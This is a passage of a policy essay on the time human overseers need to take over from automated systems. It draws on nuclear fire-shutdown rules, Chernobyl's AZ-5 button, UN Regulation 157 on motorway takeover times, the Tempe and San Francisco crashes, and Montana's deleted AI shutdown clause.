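A plant first works out how long it has before the fire makes a safe shutdown impossible. A randomly chosen regular crew then carries out the action, as realistically as possible, while someone times it. If the crew is too slow, the plant must change the action, justify a longer estimate of the time available, or go back to barriers and sprinklers. If the crew is fast enough, the action is feasible, but the plant must still show that there is enough spare time for slower crews and for problems the demonstration left out. The Nuclear Regulatory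 Commission's examples of such problems are a stiff handwheel, a locked door, smoke, the discomfort of a breathing mask, and a colleague on the far side of the site. The plant can't count members of the fire brigade as available staff, since they will be busy with the fire.

In 2004 the NRC asked a panel of six experts how much more time operators should be allowed for a real fire than they take in a demonstration. In one scenario, two operators went to separate rooms, pulled breakers and closed a valve, and kept in touch with the control room by radio. The panel had to assume that a demonstration had taken 24 minutes, and its members' estimates for a real fire ranged from 28 to 46 minutes. In a harder version, some valves had already closed when they should have stayed open. The assumed demonstration time was then 32 minutes, and the estimates ranged from 43 to 60. The panel concluded that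 the time available should be at least twice the demonstrated time, partly so that people could correct their own mistakes.

The guide offers this factor of two as an example and does not require it. The factor rests on the judgement of six experts who knew the same plants and may have overlooked the same problems. Still, applying it would show that the waterworks operator has too little time, because a typical response takes 11 minutes, which doubles to 22, and only 12 are available.

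Under the guide, plants need less proof when operators have more time. A simple action with several hours to spare needs only a short justification. The NRC warns that a plant may be unable to justify a complicated action when there are at most tens of minutes to spare. The documentation can still be long. One plant's evaluation, *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions*, covers only single fires outside the control room but runs to 98 pages, including photographs of the equipment operators would have to use and estimates of how fast the smoke detectors respond.

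### The odds of a diagnosis in time

A demonstration shows that a crew can act in time once. To estimate how often crews will fail, analysts have long used a handbook that Swain and Guttmann wrote for the NRC in 1983. Its method is called THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, and the NRC has included the handbook's tables in its training course on human reliability. For a single abnormal event with a clear alarm, the handbook gives these chances that the control-room crew has still not diagnosed it:

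| Time since the alarm | Chance of no correct diagnosis | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | certain | none given |
| 10 minutes | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 to certain |
| 20 minutes | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 |
| 30 minutes | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 60 minutes | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 330 |

Suppose a fault occurs once in ten years, and the crew must diagnose it before working a control. One design leaves them two minutes for the diagnosis and another leaves thirty. The table has no entry for two minutes, but a straight line between the first two points on logarithmic scales gives about 0.5. The expected number of missed diagnoses is then

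two minutes: 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 a year, or one in 20 years;

thirty minutes: 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 a year, or one in 10,000 years.

In this calculation, the longer window makes the crew 500 times less likely to fail. If one operator in 200 makes the right diagnosis but works the wrong control, the chance of failure hardly changes in the two-minute design. In the thirty-minute design, however, it rises from 0.001 to about 0.006, and the expected interval shrinks from 10,000 years to about 1,700. Once operators have enough time, labelling the controls well therefore reduces the risk more than giving them another hour.

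These figures are weakly supported, because Swain and Guttmann had few measurements and relied largely on expert judgement. Their curve also treats time as the main factor, which it wasn't at Three Mile Island. The crew there failed to find the open valve for 142 minutes, and the handbook puts the chance of a failure that long below 1 in 10,000. One accident can't disprove a probability estimate, and a careful analyst would have raised this one to allow for a misleading light, but most of the resulting figure would then have come from the analyst's adjustment.

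Small probabilities are also very sensitive to how much crews differ. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* gives the formula of another method, which starts from simulator data:

P = 1 − Φ[ln(T / T½) / σ].

T is the time left for diagnosis, T½ is the time a typical crew needs, σ describes the spread between crews, and Φ is the standard normal distribution. Crew times follow the same kind of long-tailed curve as the one for the waterworks. If a typical crew needs 5 minutes and one crew in six needs more than about 8 (σ = 0.5), the chance of missing a thirty-minute deadline is about 1 in 5,900. If one in six needs more than about 14 minutes (σ = 1), the chance is 1 in 27. With only two minutes, 97 percent of crews fail in the first case and 82 percent in the second. An analyst can therefore reject the two-minute design using very rough data, but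 needs good data on the slowest crews to approve the thirty-minute design.

Researchers have since compared such predictions with the performance of real crews. In an international benchmark study at the Halden simulator in Norway, 14 crews of licensed operators dealt with a burst tube in a steam generator. Nearly all of them isolated the damaged generator within the time limit. When a second fault hid the usual radiation signals, about half missed the limit, although it was slightly longer. The analysts' predictions differed widely, sometimes between teams that used the same method.

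The NRC writes that many of the older methods never had a strong basis in data, that many lack data for newer technology such as digital controls, and that the uncertainties are sometimes large enough to affect its decisions. In 2006 the Commission asked for a single method, or for guidance on when to use each one. *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2021) sets out the resulting general framework. A related method for control-room crews is meant to reduce the differences between analysts, but according to the NRC its error probabilities still come from a panel of experts.

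The methods for estimating operator error may be good enough for deciding whether to rely on a person at all, since they agree that people seldom diagnose an unfamiliar fault in two minutes. They are least trustworthy when someone uses them to argue that a crew will fail only once in thousands of attempts.

### The AZ-5 button

Soviet nuclear regulations had a clearer stop-button clause than the AI Act does. They required the protection system to end the chain reaction "automatically, quickly and reliably" when someone pressed the emergency button. At Unit 4 of the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine, an operator pressed this button, called AZ-5, at 1:23:40 a.m. on 26 April 1986, and the reactor's power surged within seconds.

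Soviet officials at first blamed the operators almost entirely. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency revised that account in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually known as INSAG-7, which reprints the findings of a later Soviet commission that had studied the reactor's design.

Control rods slow a reactor by absorbing the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. In this type of reactor, the RBMK, most rods had a length of graphite attached below the absorbing part. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so having graphite in the channel instead of water when the rod was up increased the effect of moving the rod. But the graphite was shorter than the core. When a rod was fully raised, its graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. When the rod started down, the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom.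 For a few seconds, the lower part of the core absorbed fewer neutrons, and the reaction there sped up.

In ordinary operation this did little harm, because enough rods were already partly inserted and began to slow the reaction as soon as they moved. On the night of the accident, almost all of them were fully raised. The staff were preparing to test whether a turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps as it ran down. The reactor's power had dropped almost to nothing, and xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, was building up in the core. The operators pulled out more rods to raise the power again, but reached only 200 megawatts of heat instead of the 700 in the test plan. At that level the RBMK was also dangerous because more steam in the core sped up the reaction, which made more steam.

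The test began at 1:23:04. The Soviet commission found that none of the readings required action during the next 36 seconds, and it could not establish why the operator then pressed AZ-5. Three seconds after the button was pressed, alarms showed that the power had passed 530 megawatts and was climbing too fast. At nine seconds, a signal showed rising pressure around the core, a sign that at least one fuel channel had burst. The rods needed 18 seconds to go all the way in. At that speed the graphite would take about three seconds to push through the 1.25 metres of water, so the surge came during the harmful part of the movement, while graphite was displacing water. The log records severe shocks and rods stopping before they reached the bottom.

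The IAEA group did not claim to know what started the surge. The slowing pumps had probably let more steam form, and the falling rods were "probably a decisive contributory factor". The group argued that the exact cause mattered less than the fact that a shutdown system with this flaw could have destroyed the reactor.

The button was safe only if enough rods were still in the core. Operators expressed this as a reactivity margin, counted in equivalent rods, with a lower limit of 15. Investigators later calculated that the margin was about 8 just before the test. The operators probably didn't know this, because the equipment that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes. Nobody had told them what the limit was for, and they thought it was there to help them keep the power evenly spread through the core. An article in Nuclear Engineering International,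 written from the operators' side, points out that the reactor's documents never mentioned that the protection system could do the opposite of its job when the margin was low.

According to the same article, the rules required operators to shut the reactor down if the margin fell below 15 rods. A crew that noticed the breach and pressed the emergency button would have been following the rules, but the low margin was the very condition that made the button dangerous. The Soviet commission thought, subject to further study, that using the emergency system at any time after about half past midnight would have damaged the core. If so, the reactor had no safe emergency stop for more than 50 minutes before anyone pressed the button.

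Engineers had seen the effect in late 1983, while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and Unit 4 at Chernobyl. The chief designer proposed limiting the number of rods that could be fully raised, but the plants' instructions never included the limit, and the promised design changes were not made. Many people apparently believed the dangerous conditions would never arise. The slow insertion was also partly deliberate. The designers had rejected a system that normally shut the reactor down abruptly, because such plants supplied a large share of the power on their grid.

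The operators were partly to blame. They improvised changes to the test when they couldn't reach the planned power, and the IAEA group called some of their actions "most ill judged". But many of the fixes were technical, and most had been proposed before the accident. Engineers repositioned the raised rods so that they reached 1.2 metres into the core and built a fast shutdown system that takes 2.5 seconds. The minimum margin rose to 30 rods, with a display in the control room, and operators now needed two keys to switch off the emergency protection at power.

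An inspector who had tested AZ-5 with plenty of rods in the core would have passed it. Clause (e) of the AI Act's Article 14 has the same weakness, because it requires a stop that ends in a safe state but doesn't specify the conditions in which the stop has to work. A provider can easily test its stop function while the system is running normally, but people press such buttons when something has already gone wrong. The provider would have to test the stop in those conditions too, and tell the deployer when using it is unsafe.

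### Part 53: fewer demands on operators if the plant needs them less

The NRC individually licenses the operators of conventional American power reactors. A new set of rules, Part 53, lets some plants use operators without individual licences. The commissioners approved it on 26 March 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026). It took effect on 29 April, and companies may still apply under the older rules.

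Part 53 lets a company use analysis to adapt the number and type of licensed operators to its plant. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) also describes a new category of "generally licensed" operators for self-reliant mitigation facilities, the rule's term for plants designed to limit the consequences of an accident without an operator's help. A general licence covers everyone who meets set conditions, so the NRC does not have to license each person separately. These plants still have operators, but the NRC requires less of them because the plant's safety case relies on them less.

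Part 53 sensibly requires the company to establish what a person would have to do in an accident before anyone decides how qualified that person must be. Article 26 of the AI Act requires "necessary" competence but doesn't require anyone to work out first what the person would have to do. Part 53 also gives engineers a reason to remove urgent tasks, since a design that needs no quick human action can be run by cheaper staff.

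The weak point is the analysis used to show that the operator is unnecessary. Analysts may be wrong about what can happen, as the designers of the RBMK were, and many advanced reactors have little or no operating record to check the analysis against. If the analysis misses something, the people on shift will have the lighter qualifications. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) notes that applicants must evaluate risk explicitly, through a probabilistic assessment, another systematic method or both. This requirement is a real safeguard, but the evaluation can cover only accidents that somebody has thought of.

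### Failures that nobody has listed

Most of the nuclear regime starts from a list of accidents that a plant must survive. Engineers calculate how each accident would unfold and the time available to operators. Nobody can write a complete list for a system that learns its own behaviour or carries out open-ended tasks, and engineers can't calculate the time available in an accident they haven't defined.

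The nuclear industry's own lists have been incomplete too. After Three Mile Island, plants rewrote their emergency procedures to start from symptoms, so that operators no longer had to identify the accident before they could act. If the core is losing cooling, the crew restores it, whatever caused the loss. This works because nearly all serious reactor accidents threaten the same few things, and instruments can measure most of them.

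The waterworks could likewise install a separate chlorine sensor near the outlet that closes the valve whenever the level is too high, whether the pump, its software or an intruder caused it. Under the thirty-minute convention, the company would have to install something like this. Nobody would need to predict how a learned controller might fail, as long as the over-chlorinated water has to pass the sensor early enough for the valve to close in time.

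A software agent that can send messages, move money and change other programs has no single channel through which all its actions pass. Its designers could create such channels by narrowing what it may do. They could also follow the idea behind the convention and let the agent do alone only what would be tolerable if nobody checked for half an hour. Payments above a certain size would wait, and deleted files would stay recoverable. This would make the agent slower and less useful, and it would not help with harm that nobody recognises within the half hour.

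The nuclear numbers should not be applied outside nuclear control rooms, because THERP's table describes trained crews who face a clear alarm in a control room they know, and it is uncertain even there. The burden of proof is easier to transfer: a nuclear plant has to show that people can do a job in time before it may rely on them, and Ben Green proposes a similar requirement for institutions that use algorithms.

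Such proof takes many tests. If a company's overseers handle 20 unfamiliar faults in a row without a mistake, their true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 10 percent, the figure process plants commonly allow for an operator responding to an alarm, would take 29 trials without a mistake. The calculation also assumes that the test faults are a fair sample of future ones, which the company can't check when nobody can list the possible failures.

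## Automated driving laws that set a takeover time

Road regulators have set one minimum takeover time for all drivers, whereas a nuclear plant has to work out how long its operators need for each task. Under a United Nations rule for cars that drive themselves on motorways, a car that asks its driver to take over must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself. The ten-second minimum comes from vehicle law because Article 14 of the AI Act does not apply directly to cars.

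The rule covers *conditional automation*, which is Level 3 on the car industry's scale from 0 to 5. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a report by the German parliament's research service, compares this level with Levels 2 and 4. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but the driver has to watch it constantly. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals them to. A Level 4 car can always reach a safe state without help.

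### Ten seconds, step by step

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies to systems that keep a car in its lane for long periods without driver input. It allows them only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. An amendment raised the original speed limit from 60 km/h to 130 km/h. The Regulation took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 157* (2020).

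When the system meets a situation it can't handle, it issues a **transition demand**, a request that the driver take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car carries out a **minimum-risk manoeuvre**, which normally brings it to a stop.

| Time since the demand | What must happen |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | A visual signal appears, with a sound or a vibration. Built-in screens stop showing films and other entertainment. The car keeps driving. |
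| 4 seconds at the latest | The warning becomes stronger and includes something the driver can feel. |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | The minimum-risk manoeuvre begins, with hazard lights. |
| Until standstill | The car slows, normally by no more than 4 metres per second every second. |

At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds, and braking at the normal limit takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres. If the driver never responds and the car holds its speed until the manoeuvre begins, it stops after 19 seconds and about 520 metres. From 60 km/h, it stops after 14 seconds and about 200 metres.

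For an event known in advance, such as the exit where the driver wants to leave the motorway, the Regulation requires the takeover demand to come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it, even if the driver does nothing. The deadline is therefore calculated from the car's stopping time.

Unexpected events don't always leave the driver ten seconds to take over. A car travelling at 130 km/h reaches an obstacle 150 metres ahead in just over 4 seconds. The system has to issue a takeover demand as soon as it detects an event that requires one, but it has to brake or steer to avoid an imminent collision itself. Bainbridge recommended the same division of work for failures that unfold within seconds.

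The ten-second rule also has an exception for severe failures of the system or the vehicle, such as a loss of power, after which the minimum-risk manoeuvre may begin at once. The system may then be unable to meet the Regulation's other requirements, and it need only "aim" at a safe handover. Manufacturers must declare in advance which failures they treat this way.

Unlike Article 14, the Regulation also requires checks on the overseer. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt, the car must issue a transition demand. It must also look for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If it hasn't detected at least two of these signs in the last 30 seconds, it gives a warning, and if the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. A driver who falls asleep could therefore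 go unnoticed for 30 seconds, sleep through 15 seconds of warning and have another 10 before the car begins to stop. At 130 km/h, the car would cover about two kilometres in those 55 seconds, which is acceptable only because the system is still driving.

A factory emergency stop has to work with a single action, but a car's off switch must resist accidental use, for example by needing a long or double press. The car must also make sure that the driver is in control of the steering, so that the driver can't switch off the automation with nobody steering. It also must not switch to a lesser form of assisted driving, which could leave the driver unsure who was in charge.

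The car may briefly weaken or suppress a driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision, and it may delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre. This could save a driver who wakes up and wrenches the wheel, but it would be dangerous if the detection was wrong, as it was on the 737 MAX.

### Britain and Germany leave out the number

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* calls the overseer a "user-in-charge", a person who is in the car and in a position to control it but is not doing so. Where a car must be able to demand that this person take over, the government must set requirements designed to make the transition period that follows "long enough" for the person to prepare and take control, but the Act doesn't specify a number of seconds. The car must drive safely and legally throughout the period, signal when it ends and deal safely with a user who hasn't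 responded. Everyone who may legally be a user-in-charge, including people with disabilities, must be able to perceive the demand. All these duties apply only as far as the minister considers them reasonably practicable.

The Act is most detailed on criminal liability. Under its second part, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), a user-in-charge generally commits no offence because of how the car drives. This immunity ends when the transition period runs out. But if the user does not respond and the car fails to meet its authorisation's requirement to deal with that safely, the user remains immune for what results from that failure.

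Under the Act, a driver's liability after taking over also depends on what the car had already done. Suppose the system has driven too close to a lorry, and the driver takes over and brakes sensibly but still hits it. The driver commits no offence if the collision resulted from the car's earlier driving and the driver's own conduct met the standard of a careful and competent driver. However, to rely on this immunity, the driver must first prove that they were the user-in-charge at the relevant time, so the car's records could decide the case. The section that defines a user-in-charge was not in force when the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* received royal assent.

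Germany's Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), has allowed conditional automation since a 2017 amendment. The car must show the driver "with sufficient time reserve" that a takeover is necessary. Under section 1b, drivers may turn away from the traffic but must stay alert enough to take over without delay, either when the system prompts them or when obvious circumstances show that the conditions for using it no longer hold.

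The last of these duties is hard to reconcile with the permission to look away. A burst tyre would surely count as obvious, but a roadworks sign might not if the driver is answering emails as the car passes it. In unclear cases like this, a court would have to decide after an accident what the driver should have noticed while doing something the law allowed.

Before the amendment passed, Germany's consumer federation, vzbv, objected in *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2016) that the bill did not define when a takeover request was timely. According to a paper published by the Deutscher Bundestag, the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, complained that the bill shifted the remaining risks largely onto the driver. Section 1a partly answers vzbv's objection by allowing systems that comply with applicable international rules. A German car approved under Regulation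 157 must therefore follow the ten-second rule, but the Regulation does not settle what counts as obvious.

A phrase such as "long enough" lets a regulator demand more time for a harder handover, but a fixed number is easier to enforce. An inspector can check whether a car waited ten seconds, but can't judge whether the wait was "sufficient" without measurements of how long drivers need to take over. The best rule would set a fixed minimum and require evidence that it is enough for the particular car. Regulation 157 comes close, because it requires "sufficient time" for a safe transition as well as the ten seconds.

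### How long drivers take

Ten seconds looks generous compared with average takeover times. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies that together reported 520 mean or median takeover times. The overall average of those times was 2.72 seconds, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles. The averages for different groups and situations ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

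Much of that range reflects how urgent the situation was. In one experiment, drivers braked for a bright red stop sign after 0.87 seconds on average. In another, drivers given a 60-second countdown took over after 19.8 seconds. They may have been able to act much sooner but had no reason to. Zhang and colleagues therefore call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation.

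Eriksson and Stanton reviewed 25 earlier studies in 2017 and found that drivers took over more slowly when they had more time. Drivers who had 3 seconds took 1.14 seconds on average, and those who had 7 seconds took 3.04. In Eriksson and Stanton's own simulator experiment, which set no deadline, individual drivers took from about 2 to 26 seconds. At that pace, some drivers would miss a ten-second limit. The stronger warning at four seconds is meant to make them respond faster.

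Zhang and colleagues found that people took longer to take over when they were holding a device or doing something visual, and when the takeover request was only visual or there was no request. Regulation 157 addresses part of this by requiring a sound or vibration and requiring the built-in screen to switch off, but this doesn't affect a phone in the driver's hand. Age had no consistent effect. People who had already experienced a takeover earlier in the same experiment responded faster, so the average times are probably too short for a driver whose first real takeover comes after months of uneventful motorway trips. None of the three laws requires drivers to have practised taking over.

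An average also doesn't show how long the slowest people take. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues include, older drivers who were reading when the request came took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a lognormal curve, like the waterworks operators' times, about half of them would not have acted after four seconds, and about 1 in 80 would not have acted after ten. The ten-second estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve's tail, which a small experiment cannot establish. Still, Martens and Zhang (2020) make the same point about averages in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, where they describe collisions as outliers in the distribution of takeover times.

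Takeover times measured in simulators may also be misleading. Liang and colleagues calculated an average time of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in real cars, reported by four manufacturers. The drivers were mostly trained test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so we can infer little from their times about how quickly an owner watching a film would take over.

Earlier reviews broadly support the choice of 10 seconds. One concluded that less than 7 seconds was too little for a fully distracted driver. Another concluded that 10 seconds seemed adequate, but that the driver's condition and the traffic also matter.

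Liang and colleagues think that a longer minimum takeover time improves safety only up to a point. Drivers tend to overreact when they have too little time, but may take a very early request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long each driver will need in the current traffic and add a buffer. A parent turning round to a child in the back seat would then get more time than someone already watching the road. This would be a sensible addition to a fixed minimum but a risky replacement for it, because the car would be most likely to misjudge the unusual driver who most needs the extra seconds.

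### Steering comes back before understanding

Researchers measure takeover time to different endpoints. Some record when the driver looks at the road or takes hold of the wheel. Zhang and colleagues measured the time until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. Liang and colleagues used the first deliberate input, which studies usually define as turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake more than 10 percent of the way down.

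The choice matters because physical readiness is partly a reflex. Two studies cited by Liang and colleagues found that the time drivers needed to get ready to use the controls hardly changed across situations. The time they need to decide what to do depends much more on the traffic. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic.

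Even a driver who deliberately turns the wheel may not have understood the situation. They may steer away from a stationary lorry without seeing the motorcycle in the next lane. Martens and Zhang note that their meta-analysis measured how quickly people took over, not how well.

In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues studied how well drivers control a car after taking over from automation. In their driving simulator, the automation handed back control either at regular intervals or after the driver had been looking away from the road. Drivers who could predict the handover steered more steadily after about 10 seconds, but drivers in both conditions needed around 35 to 40 seconds to gain stable control of their lane position. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 1.4 kilometres in 40 seconds.

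The experiment's results mean that a takeover isn't complete when the automation switches off. A car that hands over just before a sharp bend or a busy junction can meet the ten-second rule and still leave its driver to handle the hardest part of the road while regaining steady control. The results don't mean that the law should give every driver 40 seconds before the car stops, because drivers in the experiment were already steering for that whole period, and people can't regain steady control without driving.

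Regulation 157 allows for this in a small way. After the system switches off, the car may keep correcting the steering for a while, gradually reducing its help. Automatic emergency braking also stays on.

The Regulation's check for attention is weaker. When a driver takes hold of the wheel after a transition demand, the car may switch off the automation once it confirms that the driver is attentive. Drivers count as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or turning their head towards the driving task. These are reasonable things for a camera to measure, and they would exclude a driver who grabs the wheel while still looking at a phone, but they can't show whether the driver knows why the car issued the demand.

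A manufacturer could test this in a simulator by pausing the scene just after the takeover and asking drivers which vehicles are around them and what has gone wrong. In a second test, it could introduce a hazard 20 seconds after the takeover and record whether drivers deal with it.

### Tempe: a monitor with a fifth of a second

An automated driving system can issue a transition demand only if it detects that it needs help. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The safety operator behind the wheel was there to watch the road and intervene, and was not entitled to a warning.

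According to the NTSB's report on the crash, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. With each change it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she was crossing the car's path. It recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second after that point before acting, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 3.5 metres from Herzberg.

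No driver could have used that warning. The operator's time to react began when Herzberg became visible, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The operator had been looking down at a phone that was streaming a television show and looked up about a second before the impact.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also criticised how Uber assessed risk and supervised its operators. The company had reduced the crew from two people to one and had no adequate safeguard against the complacency that comes with long, uneventful monitoring. The Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking were switched off while Uber's system was driving. Uber therefore relied on one person as the final safeguard, doing the kind of monitoring that Bainbridge had warned about.

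A ten-second rule would not have saved Herzberg, because the system did not detect the danger until it was too late to request a takeover. Regulation 157 requires the system to "recognise all situations" in which it must hand back control, but a manufacturer can't test every situation. The regulation is safer in that it does not rely on the driver to notice what the system has missed, so an approved car must avoid foreseeable and preventable collisions by itself. German law returns some of that job to the driver, who is allowed to look away but must still notice obvious circumstances.

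### San Francisco: a car that stopped and then pulled over

When no driver is in the car, the car depends entirely on its automated fallback. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but ran over her before stopping. It then pulled over to get out of traffic, as it was designed to do after some collisions, and dragged her about 6 metres, reaching roughly 11 km/h.

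According to the recall notice Cruise filed the following month, the software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and did not register that a person was under the car. Pulling over after a minor side impact is sensible, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. But this car was already in the safest state it could reach, and pulling over caused the woman further serious injuries. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay where they were after such a crash.

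Regulation 157 did not apply to the taxi, but it shows how hard it is to write a rule for this situation. After a minimum-risk manoeuvre, a car may not move off again without manual input, which would have kept a car like Cruise's in place. After an emergency manoeuvre, the system continues to operate and the car may drive off automatically. A separate provision requires the car to respond to any collision that a competent and careful driver would recognise, for example by stopping. Which of these rules governs a particular stop depends on whether the system has correctly identified what happened, which Cruise's system failed to do in San Francisco.

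German law is more specific about driverless cars than Article 14 is about AI systems. If a passenger or remote supervisor deactivates the car, or the car loses its radio link to the supervisor, it must bring itself to a "risk-minimal state", stopped in the safest possible place with its hazard lights on. The *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* then requires the supervisor to contact the people in the car immediately and take any steps needed to keep traffic safe. Someone therefore remains responsible after the stop, but a supervisor talking to the passengers could still miss a person trapped under the car.

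Under the German definition, the car must also account for the safety of other road users and bystanders. A human driver who had just felt the car run over someone would normally get out and look. A driverless car needs sensors that can detect a person beneath it, or a rule that keeps it still until someone has checked. Under that rule, some cars will block a road after trivial bumps, but a tow truck can remove them.

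### How much rests on the fallback

The ten-second requirement constrains the manufacturer more than the driver. To sell a car under Regulation 157, the manufacturer has to build a system that can normally keep driving safely for ten seconds after requesting a takeover, and then stop the car if the driver has not responded. A system that needed the driver to take over within two seconds would not qualify. The 737 MAX, by contrast, depended on its pilots responding quickly.

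A late response is also much less dangerous in such a car than at the waterworks, where it sends bad water to the town. Suppose that 1 driver in 80 misses the limit and that the minimum-risk manoeuvre ends badly once in 100 attempts, a figure invented for the example. The chance of harm from lateness is then

1/80 × 1/100 = 1/8,000

for each takeover. If half of the slow drivers could be made to respond in time, the risk would halve, but a fallback ten times more reliable would reduce it tenfold. Once a law requires a fallback, better stopping may therefore save more people than faster drivers.

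Multiplying the two figures is valid only if the failures are independent, as with the safeguards in a refinery. A fault in the power supply or the main computer could both trigger the demand and weaken the car's ability to stop. The driver would then be most needed when the Regulation no longer guarantees ten seconds. A manufacturer can reduce this risk by giving the fallback separate power, brakes and sensors, though these add to the price.

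Regulation 157 allows systems to operate above 60 km/h only if they can change lanes during the minimum-risk manoeuvre, so that they can try to reach the hard shoulder. Systems limited to 60 km/h may stop in their own lane. A car stopped there may do little harm in a traffic jam, but it can become a hazard to the vehicles behind it once the jam clears.

There is little evidence on this from ordinary traffic. The German parliament's research service reports that Germany had approved two systems under the Regulation by April 2026, from Mercedes-Benz and BMW. Each cost customers about €6,000 extra, and nobody has published sales figures. In early 2026 both companies said they would drop the systems, citing high costs and low demand. German law requires such cars to record their takeover requests, so researchers could compare real response times with the simulator results if manufacturers released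 the data.

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers will have to present a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and run a safety management system. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* says the framework does not cover assisted driving. The regulatory tracker GlobalAutoRegs lists the fallback requirements among the parts that negotiators amended shortly before the vote.

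A safety case can cover situations that no fixed number can, such as a person under the car. It also gives the manufacturer more freedom to choose which situations to examine, so its value depends heavily on how hard the authorities question it. The FIA, an international federation of motoring clubs, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but called them a beginning, not the definitive validation of the technology. Authorities could start by asking each applicant what its car would do after a collision like the one in San Francisco, then test the answer with a dummy under the car.

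## Shutdown duties for AI-run infrastructure and frontier models

A driverless car can stop at the roadside and wait for a tow truck, but a waterworks has to keep supplying its town while someone repairs the controller. In 2025 Montana's legislature considered a bill with requirements for both shutting down the AI and maintaining service afterwards, but removed those requirements before passing it.

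### What Montana took out

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), also known as SB 212, mainly limits the state's power to restrict private use of computers. As introduced, it also placed three duties on deployers whose AI systems controlled critical infrastructure, even in part. They had to:

- be able to disable the AI's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time";
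- consider, "as appropriate", what a full shutdown might disrupt;
- adopt, review every year and test a policy for keeping the facility running and under control without the AI.

A Senate committee voted 13 to 0 in February to amend the bill, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page *MT SB212* (2025), and the governor signed it on 16 April. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) notes that the amended version dropped the shutdown requirement. LegiScan still lists the law under a title about "requiring shutdowns".

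The enacted section, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires deployers only to write a "reasonable" risk management policy that considers a recognised framework. They write it "after deploying the system", with no deadline and no duty to test it. A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts as compliance, and the section doesn't require that plan to cover AI. One of the frameworks it names, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends mechanisms for deactivating an AI system that misbehaves, as Perez notes. But deployers may choose a different framework, and those that choose NIST's only have to consider its advice.

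The law also covers fewer systems than the original bill. MultiState counts 22 categories of critical facility, including power plants and water systems, but the law applies only if the AI makes, or is a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision", which the Act doesn't define. The Act exempts AI that performs "a narrow procedural task", and the water company could argue that adjusting a chlorine pump is such a task.

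A less visible change, to the bill's examples of a compelling government interest, may matter more in future. The Act allows restrictions on computing only where they serve such an interest, and the original bill listed shutting down AI-controlled facilities and returning them to human control as an example. The version that the Montana Legislature passed replaced this with ensuring that a facility develops a risk management policy. The list is not exhaustive, so a city or state agency could still try to justify a shutdown rule, but this would be harder without the original example in the law.

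### Three questions for the deleted clause

The clause depended on someone at the plant still being able to run it. It required no qualification or minimum amount of practice, so an operator who had only watched the AI for ten years would have met its terms. Testing the fallback would have revealed some of the loss of skill, but the wording ("implement, annually review, and test") leaves it unclear whether the test had to be annual.

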